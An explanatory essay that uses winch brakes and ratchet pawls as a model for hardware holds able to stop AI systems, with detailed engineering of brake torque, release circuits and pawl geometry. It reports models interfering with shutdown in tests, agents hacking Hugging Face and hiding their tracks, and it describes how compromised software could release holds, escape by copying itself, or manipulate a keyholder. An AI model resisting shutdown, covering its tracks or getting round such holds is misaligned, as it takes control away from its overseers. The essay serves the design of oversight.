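# Winch brakes and ratchet locks as a model for stopping AI systems in hardware

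## What holds a hanging load, and what the comparison with AI claims

A winch lifts, lowers or drags a load with rope wound on a turning drum. It also needs a way to hold a hanging load in place when nobody is lifting or lowering it, especially when the power fails. Two old devices do this. One is a brake held shut by springs, and the other is a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Both are holds, meaning devices that keep something stopped until something else releases them.

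Operators of AI systems have a roughly similar problem. An AI program may steer a robot, help to run a power grid or carry out tasks by itself across thousands of servers, and its operators want to be able to stop it even if it has gone wrong or is working against them. In those cases, a stop command that the program itself has to carry out may fail. A mechanism built into the hardware, such as a robot's joints, a data centre's power supply or the chips, might still work. Whether it does depends on whether it shares certain features of winches that are easy to take for granted.

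### The winch and its load

A factory crane lifts with a winch. *Overhead and gantry cranes*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, defines the drum as the cylinder that the rope winds around and the load as the total weight on the hook. A motor turns the drum through gears that reduce speed and increase torque, or turning force.

A load of 1,000 kilograms hangs from a rope wound on a drum 0.4 metres across. Gravity pulls the load down with a force of about 9,800 newtons. The rope leaves the drum 0.2 metres from the axis, so the load puts a torque of about 1,960 newton-metres on the drum. If the motor turns fifty times for each turn of the drum, it must supply about 39 newton-metres to balance the load, friction aside. It must supply the same torque whether the load is rising steadily, sinking steadily or standing still. The load always pulls in the same direction, so the drum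 unwinds if the motor stops supplying torque.

A motor can hold a load still if its electronics supply just enough current, but this is a poor way to hold it. The current has to flow the whole time, and all of the power becomes heat because a motionless load takes up no energy. The controller also has to keep working. If the supply fails, the torque disappears at once and the load drives the gears backwards. Some hoists use a worm gear, a screw that turns a toothed wheel, at an angle that prevents the load from speeding up as it descends. OSHA doesn't require these hoists to have a separate means of controlling the lowering speed, but it still requires them to have a brake.

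The relevant brake is a holding brake, which automatically prevents motion when the power is off. Every hoisting unit must have at least one, acting on the motor shaft or the gears. In the common spring-applied design, springs press the friction surfaces together, and the brake opens only while a powered coil or hydraulic pressure overcomes the springs.

Unlike a brake, which relies on friction, a ratchet relies on the shape of its parts. Its toothed wheel turns with the drum, and the pawl, a pivoted catch, rides over the sloping backs of the teeth as the rope winds in. When the drum starts to turn back, a tooth hits the pawl and stops, and the weight of the load presses the two together. A person or mechanism has to lift the pawl clear before the winch can lower anything.

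### Setting and releasing

Setting a hold means engaging it, and releasing it means making it let go. The two can have very different requirements. A spring-applied brake sets when a current stops flowing, so a cut cable, a blown fuse or a pressed stop button will each set it. To release it, the supply must be live, a switch must close, and the coil must pull hard enough to overcome the springs. A hold's release path is everything that must act, in sequence, for it to let go.

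Some brakes work the other way round and hold only while someone applies them. The crane rule allows a foot brake on the carriage that moves the hoist sideways, and requires that brake to release when the driver's foot comes off the pedal. This is tolerable on level rails, where gravity does not pull the carriage along. A hoist with only this kind of brake would drop its load if the driver fainted.

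Because the hoist's brake sets when power goes, an emergency stop can be very plain. OSHA defines the emergency stop switch as one that cuts electric power independently of the regular operating controls. The switch sends the brake no message, and the brake does not need one. This is the usual sense of fail-safe: built so that the loss of power or of a signal leads to the safe state. (The crane rule's own definition is wider and covers any provision that automatically stops or safely controls a motion in which a malfunction occurs.)

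Designers need to plan a brake's release as carefully as its setting. Suppose the power fails while the driver is lowering a load, and comes back a minute later with the control handle still in the "lower" position. If the returning current alone could open the brake and start the motor, the load would move unexpectedly. So on cranes whose controls do not return to neutral by themselves, the rule requires a device that disconnects the motors when power fails and keeps them from restarting until someone moves the handle to "off" or operates a reset.

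### When a trained model runs the machine

The drum of a simple winch is controlled by hand or by a short program that an engineer wrote and can read. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model produces the outputs its makers want. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) points out that the largest models have become opaque to their creators; one of its examples, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters. Nobody can read such a program and work out what it will do with a signal that opens a brake.

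Software is compromised if it may act against its operator, whether because an intruder has altered it, it contains an error, or the AI itself has aims that conflict with the operator's. How likely each cause is and how to prevent it are separate, disputed questions. The cause matters less to the designer of a hold, because in all three cases it is prudent to assume that the software will send any signal it can, at the worst moment. Mickens and colleagues start from a similar worst case, in which the attacker is the trained model.

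One response is to train the model to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure even if they finished the task. The draft has not yet shaped any model. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the draft towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and to use it for models from 2027 on.

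Philosophers and computer scientists call the general task the shutdown problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the goal as an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise works competently. He reviews tests in which some models interfered with a software shutdown, and finds the evidence too limited to show that models would do the same where a catastrophe was at stake. He also argues that the proposed technical methods substantially reduce performance.

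The winch is an attractive comparison for AI because its hold doesn't depend on cooperation. The springs in a brake clamp just as hard whether the controller is cooperative or hostile, so the operator doesn't need to know which it is. Training a model to cooperate is still useful, because a cooperative model could put down what it is carrying before it stops, or warn its operators that a safeguard has broken, and a brake can't do either. Better training also makes the hold necessary less often. But the hold is there for when training fails, and one that needs the model's cooperation wouldn't help then.

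### Three tests for a hold

A winch brake has three properties that an ordinary off switch may lack. Each can serve as a test for a proposed hold on an AI system:

1. It sets without a command. Loss of power, or of a signal that should keep arriving, is enough.
2. Software alone cannot release it. At least one step in the release path is beyond the reach of any program that might be compromised, for instance a key that a person must turn.
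3. It is simple enough to check completely. An inspector can examine every part that matters and establish that the hold will work.

A hoist with a spring-applied brake and a hand-operated switch passes all three. The same hoist may not pass if a computer controls it, even with the same brake. If the program controls the current to the coil, the brake still sets by itself in a power cut, but the program can open it whenever there is power. Checking only whether the brake is fail-safe will not reveal this problem.

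A hold that needs a person to turn a key still passes the software test, because the program cannot release it alone. But a persuasive model might talk that person into turning the key, so the hold's security depends on the person. Mickens and colleagues plan for administrators whom a model has manipulated.

A mechanic can check a brake completely by taking it apart, measuring the wear on its linings, putting it back together and hanging a test weight on the hook. A modern chip allows very little of this, and several of the proposals for AI put the stopping mechanism inside a chip.

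### Who has already borrowed from industry

Several authors have looked to industrial safety equipment for ways to stop AI. The example closest to a winch is the elevator in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water supply and city traffic. It describes how Elisha Otis won over a wary public at the New York World's Fair in 1854 by having the cable cut while his elevator hung above the crowd. A brake caught the car at once. Losing the cable set the brake, so nobody had to order it to act.

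The core principle of the brakes Microsoft went on to propose was that the AI system should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate if it showed unintended behaviour. Unlike Otis's brake, such a system has to detect its own fault and then act on it. A further proposal, to run these AI systems only in licensed data centres with a second, separate means of intervention, is closer to a brake that works independently of the system it stops.

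Microsoft also raised the objection that a capable AI might work around its brakes. It replied in 2023 that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the day, and found them not capable enough to evade oversight and become hard to shut down. That finding covered only those two models, so it left open whether the brakes would withstand a stronger one. It is also less reassuring now. Reuters reported that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. By September, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was citing the incident as a "warning shot".

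Refineries and chemical plants supply another precedent. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the "kill switches" that bills in Congress would require for AI with the safety systems that halt a plant when they identify hazardous conditions. Those safety systems act on measurements, so they work only as well as they recognise the hazard. The AI versions in the briefing would also be much slower than a winch brake, because before anyone can give the order, someone has to find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

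*Guillotine* uses nuclear power plants and aircraft electronics as models, and one of its proposals is to have electromechanical switches disconnect a data centre's cables. In September 2026, Hall interviewed Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* Nitzberg starts with the single big switch that shuts off every machine in a factory. For AI, he suggests chips that stop working unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute. This is a dead-man's switch, a device that stops a machine unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Like the spring-applied brake, it engages when an input is lost.

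### Two assumptions that a winch satisfies

Even a hold that passes all three tests is useful only if stopping is the right thing to do. On a winch it nearly always is, because the load can hang on the brake until an engineer arrives. But if an AI system is balancing an electricity grid or directing emergency services, these still need control after it stops, so something else has to take over at once. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may do more collateral damage; cutting power to a whole data centre is very different from cutting it to one chip. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, another of Hall's interviewees, wants controls that can "safely degrade" a system as well as stop it.

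Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that companies would have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that was easy to build, because a shutdown would interrupt their operations and set them back against competitors. The same companies would probably want a hold that releases quickly, and compromised software might exploit any shortcut in the release path.

The comparison also assumes that the whole load hangs in one place. The weight on a crane's hook passes through one rope to one drum, so a brake on that drum holds all of it. Software can run as many copies in many places. Vermeer calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, provided the defenders know where the system is running. He considers doing the same across the world almost impossible. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise write that stopping an agent that had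 escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge might require several broad shutdowns at once, which different owners would have to coordinate.

It is hard to say how often this assumption fails in practice. Seven hundred agents may all run on the servers of one company, which could cut them off together. Vermeer thought that local measures could have been enough for the incidents known by September 2026. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for an AI system that runs only on its operator's own machines. It is false for a system that has copied itself elsewhere, and a better hold on the original machines would not affect the copies.

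## The spring-applied brake and the circuit that releases it

Manufacturers sell more than 250,000 electromagnetic brakes a year in Europe for hoists and lifts, according to the trade journal Hoist Magazine. Springs close the brake and a coil opens it. The mechanical part is easy to understand and calculate. The circuit that switches the coil on and off determines whether software can release the load. This circuit can also fail without any software involved, as happened in 1996 when a crane at a steel plant kept lowering a ladle after the operator had cut the power.

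### One cycle of the brake

The rotating part of the brake is a disc with friction lining on both faces. It sits on splines, ridges that make it turn with the motor shaft but let it slide a little along the shaft. The disc is between a fixed surface and the armature, a steel plate that can move towards the disc or away from it. The springs are behind the armature, along with a coil of wire in a steel housing.

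When the hoist is at rest, no current flows in the coil. The springs push the armature against the disc and the disc against the fixed surface, so the shaft can't turn. When current flows, the coil becomes a magnet that pulls the armature back across a small air gap and compresses the springs (Bullick, 2014, *Spring Set Brakes*). The disc can then turn freely. When the current stops, the magnetic pull fades and the springs clamp the disc again.

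The brake takes time to release and to set because the current in its coil can't rise or fall instantly. Bodine Electric's *Electromagnetic Holding Brakes for Small Gearmotors and Motors* (2024) gives 32 milliseconds for a small brake to release and 60 to set. Hoist Magazine puts the setting time for hoist brakes at 30 to 200 milliseconds, during which a hanging load picks up speed.

The trade used to call these brakes "failsafe". Hoist Magazine reports that makers have mostly dropped the word for liability reasons and now write "spring applied", though failures are very rare and often come from poor maintenance. The newer name is also more accurate, because the springs will press on the disc when the power fails, but whether they press hard enough to hold the load has to be calculated.

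### How hard the springs must press

The torque that a disc brake can resist is

T = n · μ · F · r

where n is the number of friction faces, μ is the coefficient of friction (the friction force divided by the force pressing the surfaces together), F is the spring force and r is the mean radius of the lining. Each face produces a friction force of μF at a distance r from the axis. The same springs press on both faces, so a two-faced disc gives twice the torque of a single face for the same spring force.

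If a load of 2,000 kilograms hangs from a drum of 0.15 metres radius, it pulls with 19,620 newtons and puts a torque of 2,943 newton-metres on the drum. With 40:1 gearing between motor and drum, and ignoring friction in the gears, a brake on the motor shaft must resist one-fortieth of that torque, or 73.6 newton-metres. A margin of 25 percent raises the required brake rating to 92 newton-metres.

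If the disc has two faces, a friction coefficient of 0.35 and a mean radius of 0.08 metres, the required spring force is 92 / (2 × 0.35 × 0.08), or about 1,640 newtons. This force, roughly the weight of two adults, is enough to hold a two-tonne load.

If oil leaks onto the lining and cuts the coefficient of friction to 0.2, the springs press as hard as before, but the brake gives only about 53 newton-metres against a load that needs 73.6, and the load slips. This happens even though the electrical circuit has worked correctly, with the coil off and the brake set. In this example the load starts to slip once the coefficient drops below 0.28, so the 25 percent margin covers the loss of only a fifth of the friction.

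### What the US rules require

The 25 percent comes from OSHA's crane rule, which sets a holding brake's minimum torque as a percentage of the torque needed to hoist a full load, measured where the brake acts. The percentage depends on the type of control braking, a separate means of keeping a descending load from accelerating out of control once the holding brake is open. Control braking may be electrical, using the motor to resist the descent, or mechanical, using friction.

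| Arrangement | Minimum torque of each holding brake |
|---|---|
| One holding brake, control braking not mechanical | 125% |
| One holding brake, mechanical control braking | 100% |
| Two holding brakes | 100% |

Without gear friction, a brake rated at 100 percent of the load torque could hold a still load but would have no torque left to slow a moving one. The rule doesn't include its reasons, but this may be why it accepts 100 percent only where a mechanical device also slows the load or a second brake helps. California is stricter about some equipment. Its Department of Industrial Relations' *Brakes*, a general rule for hoists, requires the braking system to stop and hold up to 125 percent of the rated load when the operator lets go of the controls.

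Control braking can't replace the holding brake, as OSHA confirmed in a 2005 letter about a crane with only a worm gearbox. Electrical control braking can't even bring a falling load to a complete stop, because the motor resists the load only while turning. It can only limit the load's speed, as the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1038* notes of one emergency version.

Under the federal rule, holding brakes "shall be applied automatically when power is removed". The brake clauses don't restrict what may switch the power on, and on a modern hoist a computer program usually does this.

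### The program that opens the brake

A modern hoist motor gets its current from a drive, a cabinet of power electronics with its own processor and program. The drive has to coordinate motor and brake, because if the brake opened before the motor was producing torque, the load would drop. The usual solution is called torque proving. Invertek Drives' *Braking and Stopping* describes the sequence, and with the brake's own parts added to it the release path looks like this:

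1. A start command reaches the drive from a joystick, a push button or a supervising computer.
2. The drive feeds the motor at a low, fixed frequency, and torque builds up while the brake is still clamped.
3. The program compares the measured torque with a preset value.
4. If the torque is high enough, the program switches a relay, which connects the coil to its supply.
5. The coil pulls the armature back. The drive waits for this to happen and then brings the motor up to speed.

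To stop, the drive slows the motor, releases the relay, keeps the motor holding the load while the brake engages, and only then switches the motor off.

The timing can be tight. *Hoists and the VLT® 5000 Series*, a guide from the drive manufacturer Danfoss, gives the example of a motor that develops its rated torque at 2 hertz and a brake that takes 200 milliseconds to open. For the motor to reach 2 hertz just as the brake opens, the frequency must rise fast enough to go from 0 to 50 hertz in five seconds.

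Danfoss states that software in the drive controls the brake, and much can depend on which of two modes a technician selects in a menu. In the ordinary mode, the program opens the brake when the motor current passes a threshold and closes it if the current later drops below that threshold. But the current in a motor that is lowering a load can briefly be very small, and then the brake would slam shut at full speed. Danfoss therefore added an "extended" mode that checks the current only at the start. Danfoss warns in its guide that in this mode the brake doesn't close if the cable between drive and motor breaks. The motor would then produce no torque while the coil stayed energised, and the load would fall unless the drive detected some other fault and shut down.

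GE's manual for a comparable drive strongly recommends ensuring that a hoist can still stop its load if a single part, such as a contactor (a heavy-duty relay), malfunctions. The drive's brake control also needs a backup, because the same program checks the torque and opens the brake.

Torque proving protects against accidentally dropping the load, but it gives little protection against compromised software. A learned controller that sends commands to the drive can command the hoist to lower without defeating the torque check, and the brake will open as designed. If the compromised program can also change the drive's settings, it might lower the torque threshold until the brake opens while the motor is producing almost no torque.

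Some designs give programs even more direct control of the brake. In a cone rotor motor, which Danfoss also covers, the brake is part of the motor and opens when the motor's magnetic field pulls the rotor inwards, so any program that can magnetise the motor can release the brake. Hoist Magazine has also described brakes whose electronics vary the torque on a signal from a data network. These would stop loads more smoothly, but a program could set the torque too low.

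### A contact in series with the coil

An old and inexpensive remedy is to wire a second contact in series with the coil, so that the brake releases only when both this contact and the drive's relay are closed. Opening either one sets the brake. If a person operates the second contact with a key or a hand-held button, and no program can close it, software alone can't release the brake.

The contact gives the operator a stop that the program can't reverse, but only while the contact is open. A hoist can't work with its brake on, so someone has to close the contact for normal lifting, and the program then again controls when the brake releases.

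Cutting the coil's current closes the brake but does not stop the motor. In the worked example, the brake can resist 92 newton-metres, and the load already applies 73.6. A motor pushing downwards with another 18.4 would start to turn the closed brake and lower the load, and a motor strong enough to lift that load can supply four times as much. The switch that cuts the coil's current should therefore cut the motor's power too. Industrial drives have standard functions for both, called safe torque off (for the motor) and safe brake control (for the brake).

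The position of the contact that cuts the brake current also matters. Most hoist brakes have direct-current coils, fed through a rectifier that converts an alternating supply. Hoist Magazine describes inexperienced builders who switch the current only on the alternating side. The falling load then turns the motor, which generates current that keeps the brake open, and the load hits the ground, sometimes with no braking at all. SEW-Eurodrive's *Brake rectifier connection* forbids feeding the rectifier from the motor voltage and tells installers to switch both the alternating and direct sides on every hoist. Interrupting the direct current can produce more than 1,000 volts at the contact, so the circuit also needs spark suppression.

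People can release the brake by hand, without using the electrical circuit. SEW-Eurodrive's *Brakemotors* describes a manual release that is either a hand lever that disengages by itself or an adjustable set screw. A mechanic may need one to lower a stranded load. The lever is safer when the brake has to hold, because a screw stays where the last person left it and can leave the brake released.

### The ladle that kept descending

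In September 1996 the United Steelworkers union told OSHA about a test at a steel plant where two 450-ton overhead cranes carried molten metal at close to their capacity. An operator raised an empty ladle about 15 feet, moved the controller to its first lowering position, and pulled the main power switch in the cab. The ladle kept descending until the operator moved the controller back to neutral. Company officials, relying on information from the controller's manufacturer, said that operators had to return the controller to neutral to stop the crane after a loss of power.

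The union asked whether the crane met the holding-brake rule. OSHA replied that the employer was breaking the design rule if the brakes were not designed to set automatically. If they were designed to but didn't, and the crane stayed in service without repair, the employer was breaking the maintenance rule.

By November OSHA was less sure. The design rule might not apply, because both cranes apparently dated from before August 31, 1971. OSHA was also reconsidering what the rule meant, and had asked the standards bodies behind it whether "removed" covered a loss of power to the control circuit as well as to the hoist motor. Neither letter explains why the ladle descended.

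One possible explanation is that the ladle was powering its own brake coil. Dynamic braking slows the load by using the motor as a generator. The California Department of Industrial Relations' crane rule, *Brakes for Hoists*, notes that with a direct-current motor this may keep the coil energised if the supply fails during lowering. The rule does not require the holding brake to set automatically in this situation, because the operator can still stop or slow the load in the normal way.

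*Circuit for automatic operation of a series brake upon power loss*, a patent application by Bowers that the electrical manufacturer Square D filed in 1998, describes a crane whose brake coil is in series with its motor. When the power fails, a heavy load keeps turning the motor, which generates current that flows through the coil and holds the brake open. Some of this current also reaches the relay that is supposed to detect the power failure and keeps it closed. The load sinks at a speed limited by dynamic braking until it lands or the current becomes too weak to hold the brake open.

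This partly fits the 1996 test, since moving the controller to "off" would stop such a crane. But Bowers describes a heavy load descending at some speed other than the lowest, whereas the ladle was empty and the controller was at its first lowering position, presumably the slowest. An empty ladle for a 450-ton crane is still heavy, but the letters give neither its weight nor the type of brake. A badly adjusted or faulty brake is also possible.

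According to Bowers, emergency stop buttons and dead-man's switches can break the circuit, but they need the operator to act, and operators have sometimes defeated the dead-man's switch. A relay that monitors the incoming supply works automatically but needs adjusting for each crane. Bowers proposed a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction, to block the generated current without adjustment or action by the operator.

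It is unclear how the standards committee answered the question about "removed". An answer would belong in the March 1997 volume of *Interpretations to B30.2 Overhead and Gantry Cranes*, which contains published replies from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In a January 2003 reply, reprinted in ASME's 2005 crane standard, the committee explained that "automatically", a different word in the same clause, means that the brake sets without outside intervention when power is lost, though not necessarily at once. The committee declined to give a stopping distance.

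By that definition, a brake that waits for the operator to centre a controller doesn't set automatically. But the definition doesn't specify which power must be lost. The clause in ASME's standard refers to power "to the brake", and a coil fed by the falling load still has power. The standard also requires operators to put every controller in the off position as soon as power is lost. Doing so would have stopped the ladle, if the operator was able to do it.

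A designer should check whether anything besides the main supply could power the coil. A brake can pass every test with the load at rest, when the motor generates no current, and still stay open if the power fails during lowering, because the descending load turns the motor and the current it generates can keep the coil energized.

### Wear, heat and a sticking armature

Even with no current in the coil, a brake can hold less than its rating. As the lining wears, the armature travels further to reach the disc, so the springs extend more and press less hard. The coil must also pull across a wider gap, and may eventually fail to open the brake. Where necessary, OSHA requires a way to adjust brakes for wear. Some early wear is useful. Bodine Electric reports that a small brake rated at 15 pound-inches can easily reach 18 once use has smoothed its surfaces.

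Heat matters most in an emergency. On a hoist with a modern drive, the motor normally stops the load before the brake closes, so the lining absorbs little energy. But if the power fails during lowering, the brake has to stop a moving load. Hoist Magazine gives the example of a motor that speeds up from 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute before the brake takes effect, which raises the kinetic energy by 44 percent.

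The brake must absorb more than the energy of motion the system had when the brake closed, because the load keeps descending while it slows. A brake rated at 125 percent of the full-load torque has only a quarter of that torque to spare for slowing a full load. Ignoring gear friction, it absorbs five times the initial energy of motion. A brake rated at 150 percent absorbs three times that energy. Hot linings can also lose friction, an effect called brake fade. If the 125 percent brake loses a fifth of its friction during the stop, it can no longer slow a full load.

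An armature may also stick to the magnet after the current stops, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Hoist Motor* (2011), a discussion on an engineering forum, one contributor blamed residual magnetism for a direct-current brake that failed to engage, and reported fixing it with a contactor that cut the coil's supply. Opening a contactor would not remove magnetism left in the steel, so the fault may instead have been current lingering in the coil.

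### Two brakes

Hoists usually have a second brake to protect against these faults where a dropped load would be disastrous. OSHA requires at least two holding brakes on hoists that handle hot metal and rely on powered control braking. For molten material, ASME's 2005 standard allows either two brakes of at least 100 percent each, or a single brake of 150 percent if the hoist can also lower its load under control after a power failure.

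Two brakes, each rated at 100 percent, together give a comfortable margin. If one fails completely, the other can hold a full load but, gear friction aside, can't stop a moving one. A specification for critical lifts in Hoist Magazine avoids this problem by requiring each brake to be able to stop the rated load and hold it.

The second brake helps only if the fault that disables the first doesn't disable it too. Engineers call a fault that disables both a common-cause failure. If both brakes are on the motor shaft, a break in the shaft between them and the gears makes both useless. This may be why ASME wants one of the pair on a gear shaft. Oil from one leak could also reach both linings, and current from a motor driven by its load could keep both brake coils energized and the brakes open.

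A single false command from software can also release both brakes if one relay feeds both coils or one program controls both relays. Adding a third brake to the same circuit would protect against worn linings but not against a false command. To protect against that, at least one brake strong enough to hold the load alone needs a contact in its coil circuit that the program can't close.

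## The ratchet and pawl

A ratchet doesn't slip when oil leaks onto it, because it holds by the shape of its parts. Machinery's Handbook notes that hoists commonly use one to stop the drum turning back under load. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *§4928. Boom Hoist Mechanisms* requires the winch that raises a mobile crane's boom to have a ratchet and pawl, or another positive lock, in addition to a brake that sets by itself.

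A pawl is hard to lift while it carries the load and easy to lift once something else takes it. On most winches, the motor can take the load.

### How the load keeps the pawl in

The 2,000-kilogram load from the previous section puts a torque of 2,943 newton-metres on the drum, which has a radius of 0.15 metres. If the drum carries a ratchet wheel with a radius of 0.2 metres, the tooth pushes on the pawl with a force of 2,943 / 0.2, or about 14,700 newtons.

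The direction of this push determines whether it holds the pawl in or throws it out. Friction aside, a tooth pushes at right angles to its face. Machinery's Handbook says that where the wheel pushes the pawl, a line perpendicular to the tooth face should pass between the centre of the wheel and the pivot of the pawl. The push then swings the pawl's tip inwards, deeper into the gap between the teeth. If the line passed on the other side of the pivot, the push would swing the tip outwards, and a heavier load would eject the pawl more forcefully. (A hook-shaped pawl that the wheel pulls on needs the opposite arrangement, with the line outside the pivot.)

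In practice, the tooth face leans slightly over the tip of the pawl. Klebanov, in *Ratchets Pawls*, places the pivot so as to obtain a required angle α between the pawl's line of pressure and the perpendicular to the tooth face. Here α counts as positive if the push turns the pawl inwards. Friction resists sliding in both directions, and its strength can also be written as an angle, φ = arctan μ. For a friction coefficient μ of 0.15, φ is about 8.5 degrees. There are three cases:

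- If α is greater than φ, the load draws the pawl fully in, even if the tip first caught only the edge of the tooth.
- If α is between −φ and φ, friction keeps the pawl wherever it happens to be.
- If α is less than −φ, the load throws the pawl out.

The middle case is risky because a pawl that has caught only the edge of a tooth stays there, with a thin sliver of steel carrying the whole load. If α is also negative, only friction keeps the pawl in, and oil or vibration may reduce that friction. A cautious designer would therefore make α larger than φ.

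The pawl still has to reach the gap before the load can draw it in. Gravity or a light spring usually moves it there. A European patent application, *Ratchet pawl* (1982), adds a second lobe that rides on the teeth, so the turning wheel pushes the pawl towards the next gap. A spring is preferred in this design but not required.

### Lifting a loaded pawl

A mechanic pulling the pawl straight out of a radial tooth face has to overcome friction of 0.15 × 14,700, or about 2,200 newtons, at the tip, which is roughly the force needed to lift 225 kilograms. If the face leans over the pawl by 10 degrees, the tip also has to push the tooth back as it comes out, which lifts the load slightly and increases the force needed to 14,700 × tan(10° + 8.5°), or about 4,900 newtons.

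A long lever or a strong hydraulic cylinder could supply that force, but forcing the pawl out would be a bad way to release the load. Just before the pawl came free, the last few millimetres of tooth would carry the whole load, which would then drop.

Operators normally take the load off the pawl before releasing it. The motor hoists slightly until the tooth moves away from the pawl's tip, the pawl lifts against little more than its spring, and the motor lowers the load. The US Army's *Operator's Instructions For 40-Ton Crane Crawler Mounted* tells the operator to disengage the drum pawls by switching them off and briefly pulling the control levers to "raise". To engage them, the operator may have to push the levers briefly to "lower", which brings a tooth round to the pawl.

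### How software can release the lock

On a crane with a computer, the same procedure becomes a short series of commands:

1. Open the brake and drive the motor upwards by a few millimetres.
2. Power the solenoid (an electromagnet that moves a part or a valve) that withdraws the pawl.
3. Drive the motor downwards, or cut its torque and let the load fall.

Unloading the pawl and withdrawing it are both ordinary operations, and neither requires breaking anything. If one program can command both, software alone can release the lock. Under load, the pawl would resist withdrawal with thousands of newtons of force, but the program can unload it first.

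Modern cranes put these functions on one control network. Manitowoc's *MLC650 Service/Maintenance Manual* (2020) describes a large crawler crane whose control modules command the pumps and motors of the boom hoist, the valve that releases its brake and the valve that withdraws its pawl. When the control system loses power, a spring holds the pawl engaged. The pawl therefore passes the first of the three tests, because it sets without a command, but it seems to fail the second. On one of the boom hoists, the operator's park switch only sends a signal to a control module, which then powers the valves. A compromised module could presumably power them with the switch still set to "park". The manual doesn't describe an automatic unloading step, but a program that controls the motor could add one.

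The program may not need to unload the pawl, because a brake can keep the load off it. Manitowoc's *31000 Service/Maintenance Manual* (2015) describes another crane, whose boom hoist brakes close before the pumps stop supporting the boom. If the pawl then drops into a gap between teeth without touching one, the brakes carry the whole load. When the operator turns the park switch off, a controller withdraws the pawl while the brakes still hold, then opens the brakes once the hydraulic pressure is high enough to support the boom. Because one controller releases both, the pawl adds little protection against a fault in that controller, as with two brakes on one relay.

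A pawl can lose its independence even without software. On the 40-ton Army crane, the lever that lowers the boom also sends hydraulic pressure to a cylinder that lifts the boom pawl, according to the *Maintenance Manual For 40 Ton Crane Crawler Mounted*. At the same time, a second pawl engages elsewhere in the drive to catch the boom if a brake band slips during lowering. The handover between the two pawls needs careful adjustment. The operator's manual warns of a "live boom" if both pawls are out of their ratchets as the linkage passes through neutral.

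An older arrangement is safer in this respect. In *TM 5-3810-231-12*, another Army crane manual, the operator disengages the boom pawl with its own control before pushing the hoist lever. If that control is a handle connected to the pawl only by rods or cable, no program can operate it. A locking pin that only a person with a key can remove can protect a solenoid-operated pawl in a similar way, provided the pin is strong enough to hold against the solenoid. Someone then has to be present every time the load comes down, which is tedious on a hoist that lowers something every few minutes but reasonable for a boom that stays up all day.

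An ordinary ratchet still lets the drum wind in when the pawl is engaged, so the program can run the motor and hoist until the hook strikes the boom. Machinery's Handbook shows another tooth shape that lets the pawl block rotation both ways. A designer who wants to stop the machine completely needs that kind of lock, or has to cut the motor's power as well.

### The drop to the next tooth

A pawl can catch the wheel only where there is a tooth. With 24 teeth, the wheel may turn almost 15 degrees before the pawl catches one. On the 0.15-metre drum, 15 degrees lets out 39 millimetres of rope.

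This is a short fall, but the stop is abrupt. If nothing slows the drum, the load reaches nearly 0.9 metres per second over that distance. The rope then has to stretch to absorb the energy. For a weight that falls a height h onto a rope that would stretch by δ under the same weight at rest, the peak tension is the weight multiplied by

1 + √(1 + 2h/δ)

If h is 39 millimetres and δ is 10 millimetres, a plausible value for a few metres of wire rope, the peak is about four times the weight. The force on the tooth rises from 14,700 newtons to nearly 59,000. A shorter rope stretches less, so the shock is worse. If the motor is still connected, its inertia slows the fall, but the pawl then has to stop the motor too.

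Machinery's Handbook allows for shock by lowering the stress it considers safe for steel teeth from 28 megapascals to 17. Its formula for the spacing P of the teeth on a wheel that holds a suspended load is

P = √(F·M / (L·S·N))

where M is the torque, L is the width of the tooth, S is the safe stress, N is the number of teeth and F is a factor, 20 for wheels with more than 20 teeth. In the example P is 52 millimetres, so the teeth must be about 32 millimetres wide without shock and 53 with it. The extra width covers a force about 1.6 times as great, well short of four. The teeth would probably survive anyway, because ordinary structural steel yields only at around 250 megapascals. Other parts may not. Braden (2010), in a manual for a hydraulic hoist, warns that shock loads may break the rope, the hoist or the crane's structure.

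More teeth would shorten the fall, but smaller teeth are weaker. By the same formula, a wheel with 48 teeth would need to be twice as wide. A neater solution in the handbook is to add a second pawl, longer than the first by half the tooth spacing. One of the two then catches after at most 20 millimetres, and the teeth keep their size. In the example, this reduces the peak from four times the weight to about 3.2 times. Each pawl must still be able to carry the full load, because only one bears on a tooth at a time.

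Some designs put a friction clutch between the toothed wheel and the drum. The pawl stops the wheel at once, but the drum keeps turning against the clutch's friction until the load stops. If the clutch slips at 1.5 times the load's torque, the force on the tooth can't rise much above 22,000 newtons. But the load travels another 79 millimetres while it slows, twice as far as it fell before the pawl caught.

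The shock also makes a pawl a poor way to stop a moving load. Manitowoc tells operators not to use the park switch for this, because it could damage the boom. It tells them to bring the load to a smooth stop with the joystick, which works through the pump and motors.

### Otis's catch

Elisha Otis's elevator safety device, which Microsoft's proposal called a brake, was a toothed lock. The rope pulled on a spring at the top of the platform, holding the catches clear of the rails. If the rope broke, the spring drove the catches into the teeth. Firgelli's *Otis 1861 Hoisting Safety Catch* says that Otis's 1861 patent has a toothed rack on each of the two fixed uprights. Otis demonstrated the device publicly several years earlier, though popular accounts differ on whether it was in 1853 or 1854.

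The catches release only when the rope is under tension again, and no motor can restore that tension while the rope is broken. No signal controls the catches, so a false one can't release them. A program can release the crane's pawl, however, by having the motor or the brakes take the load for a moment, withdrawing the pawl and then letting the load go.

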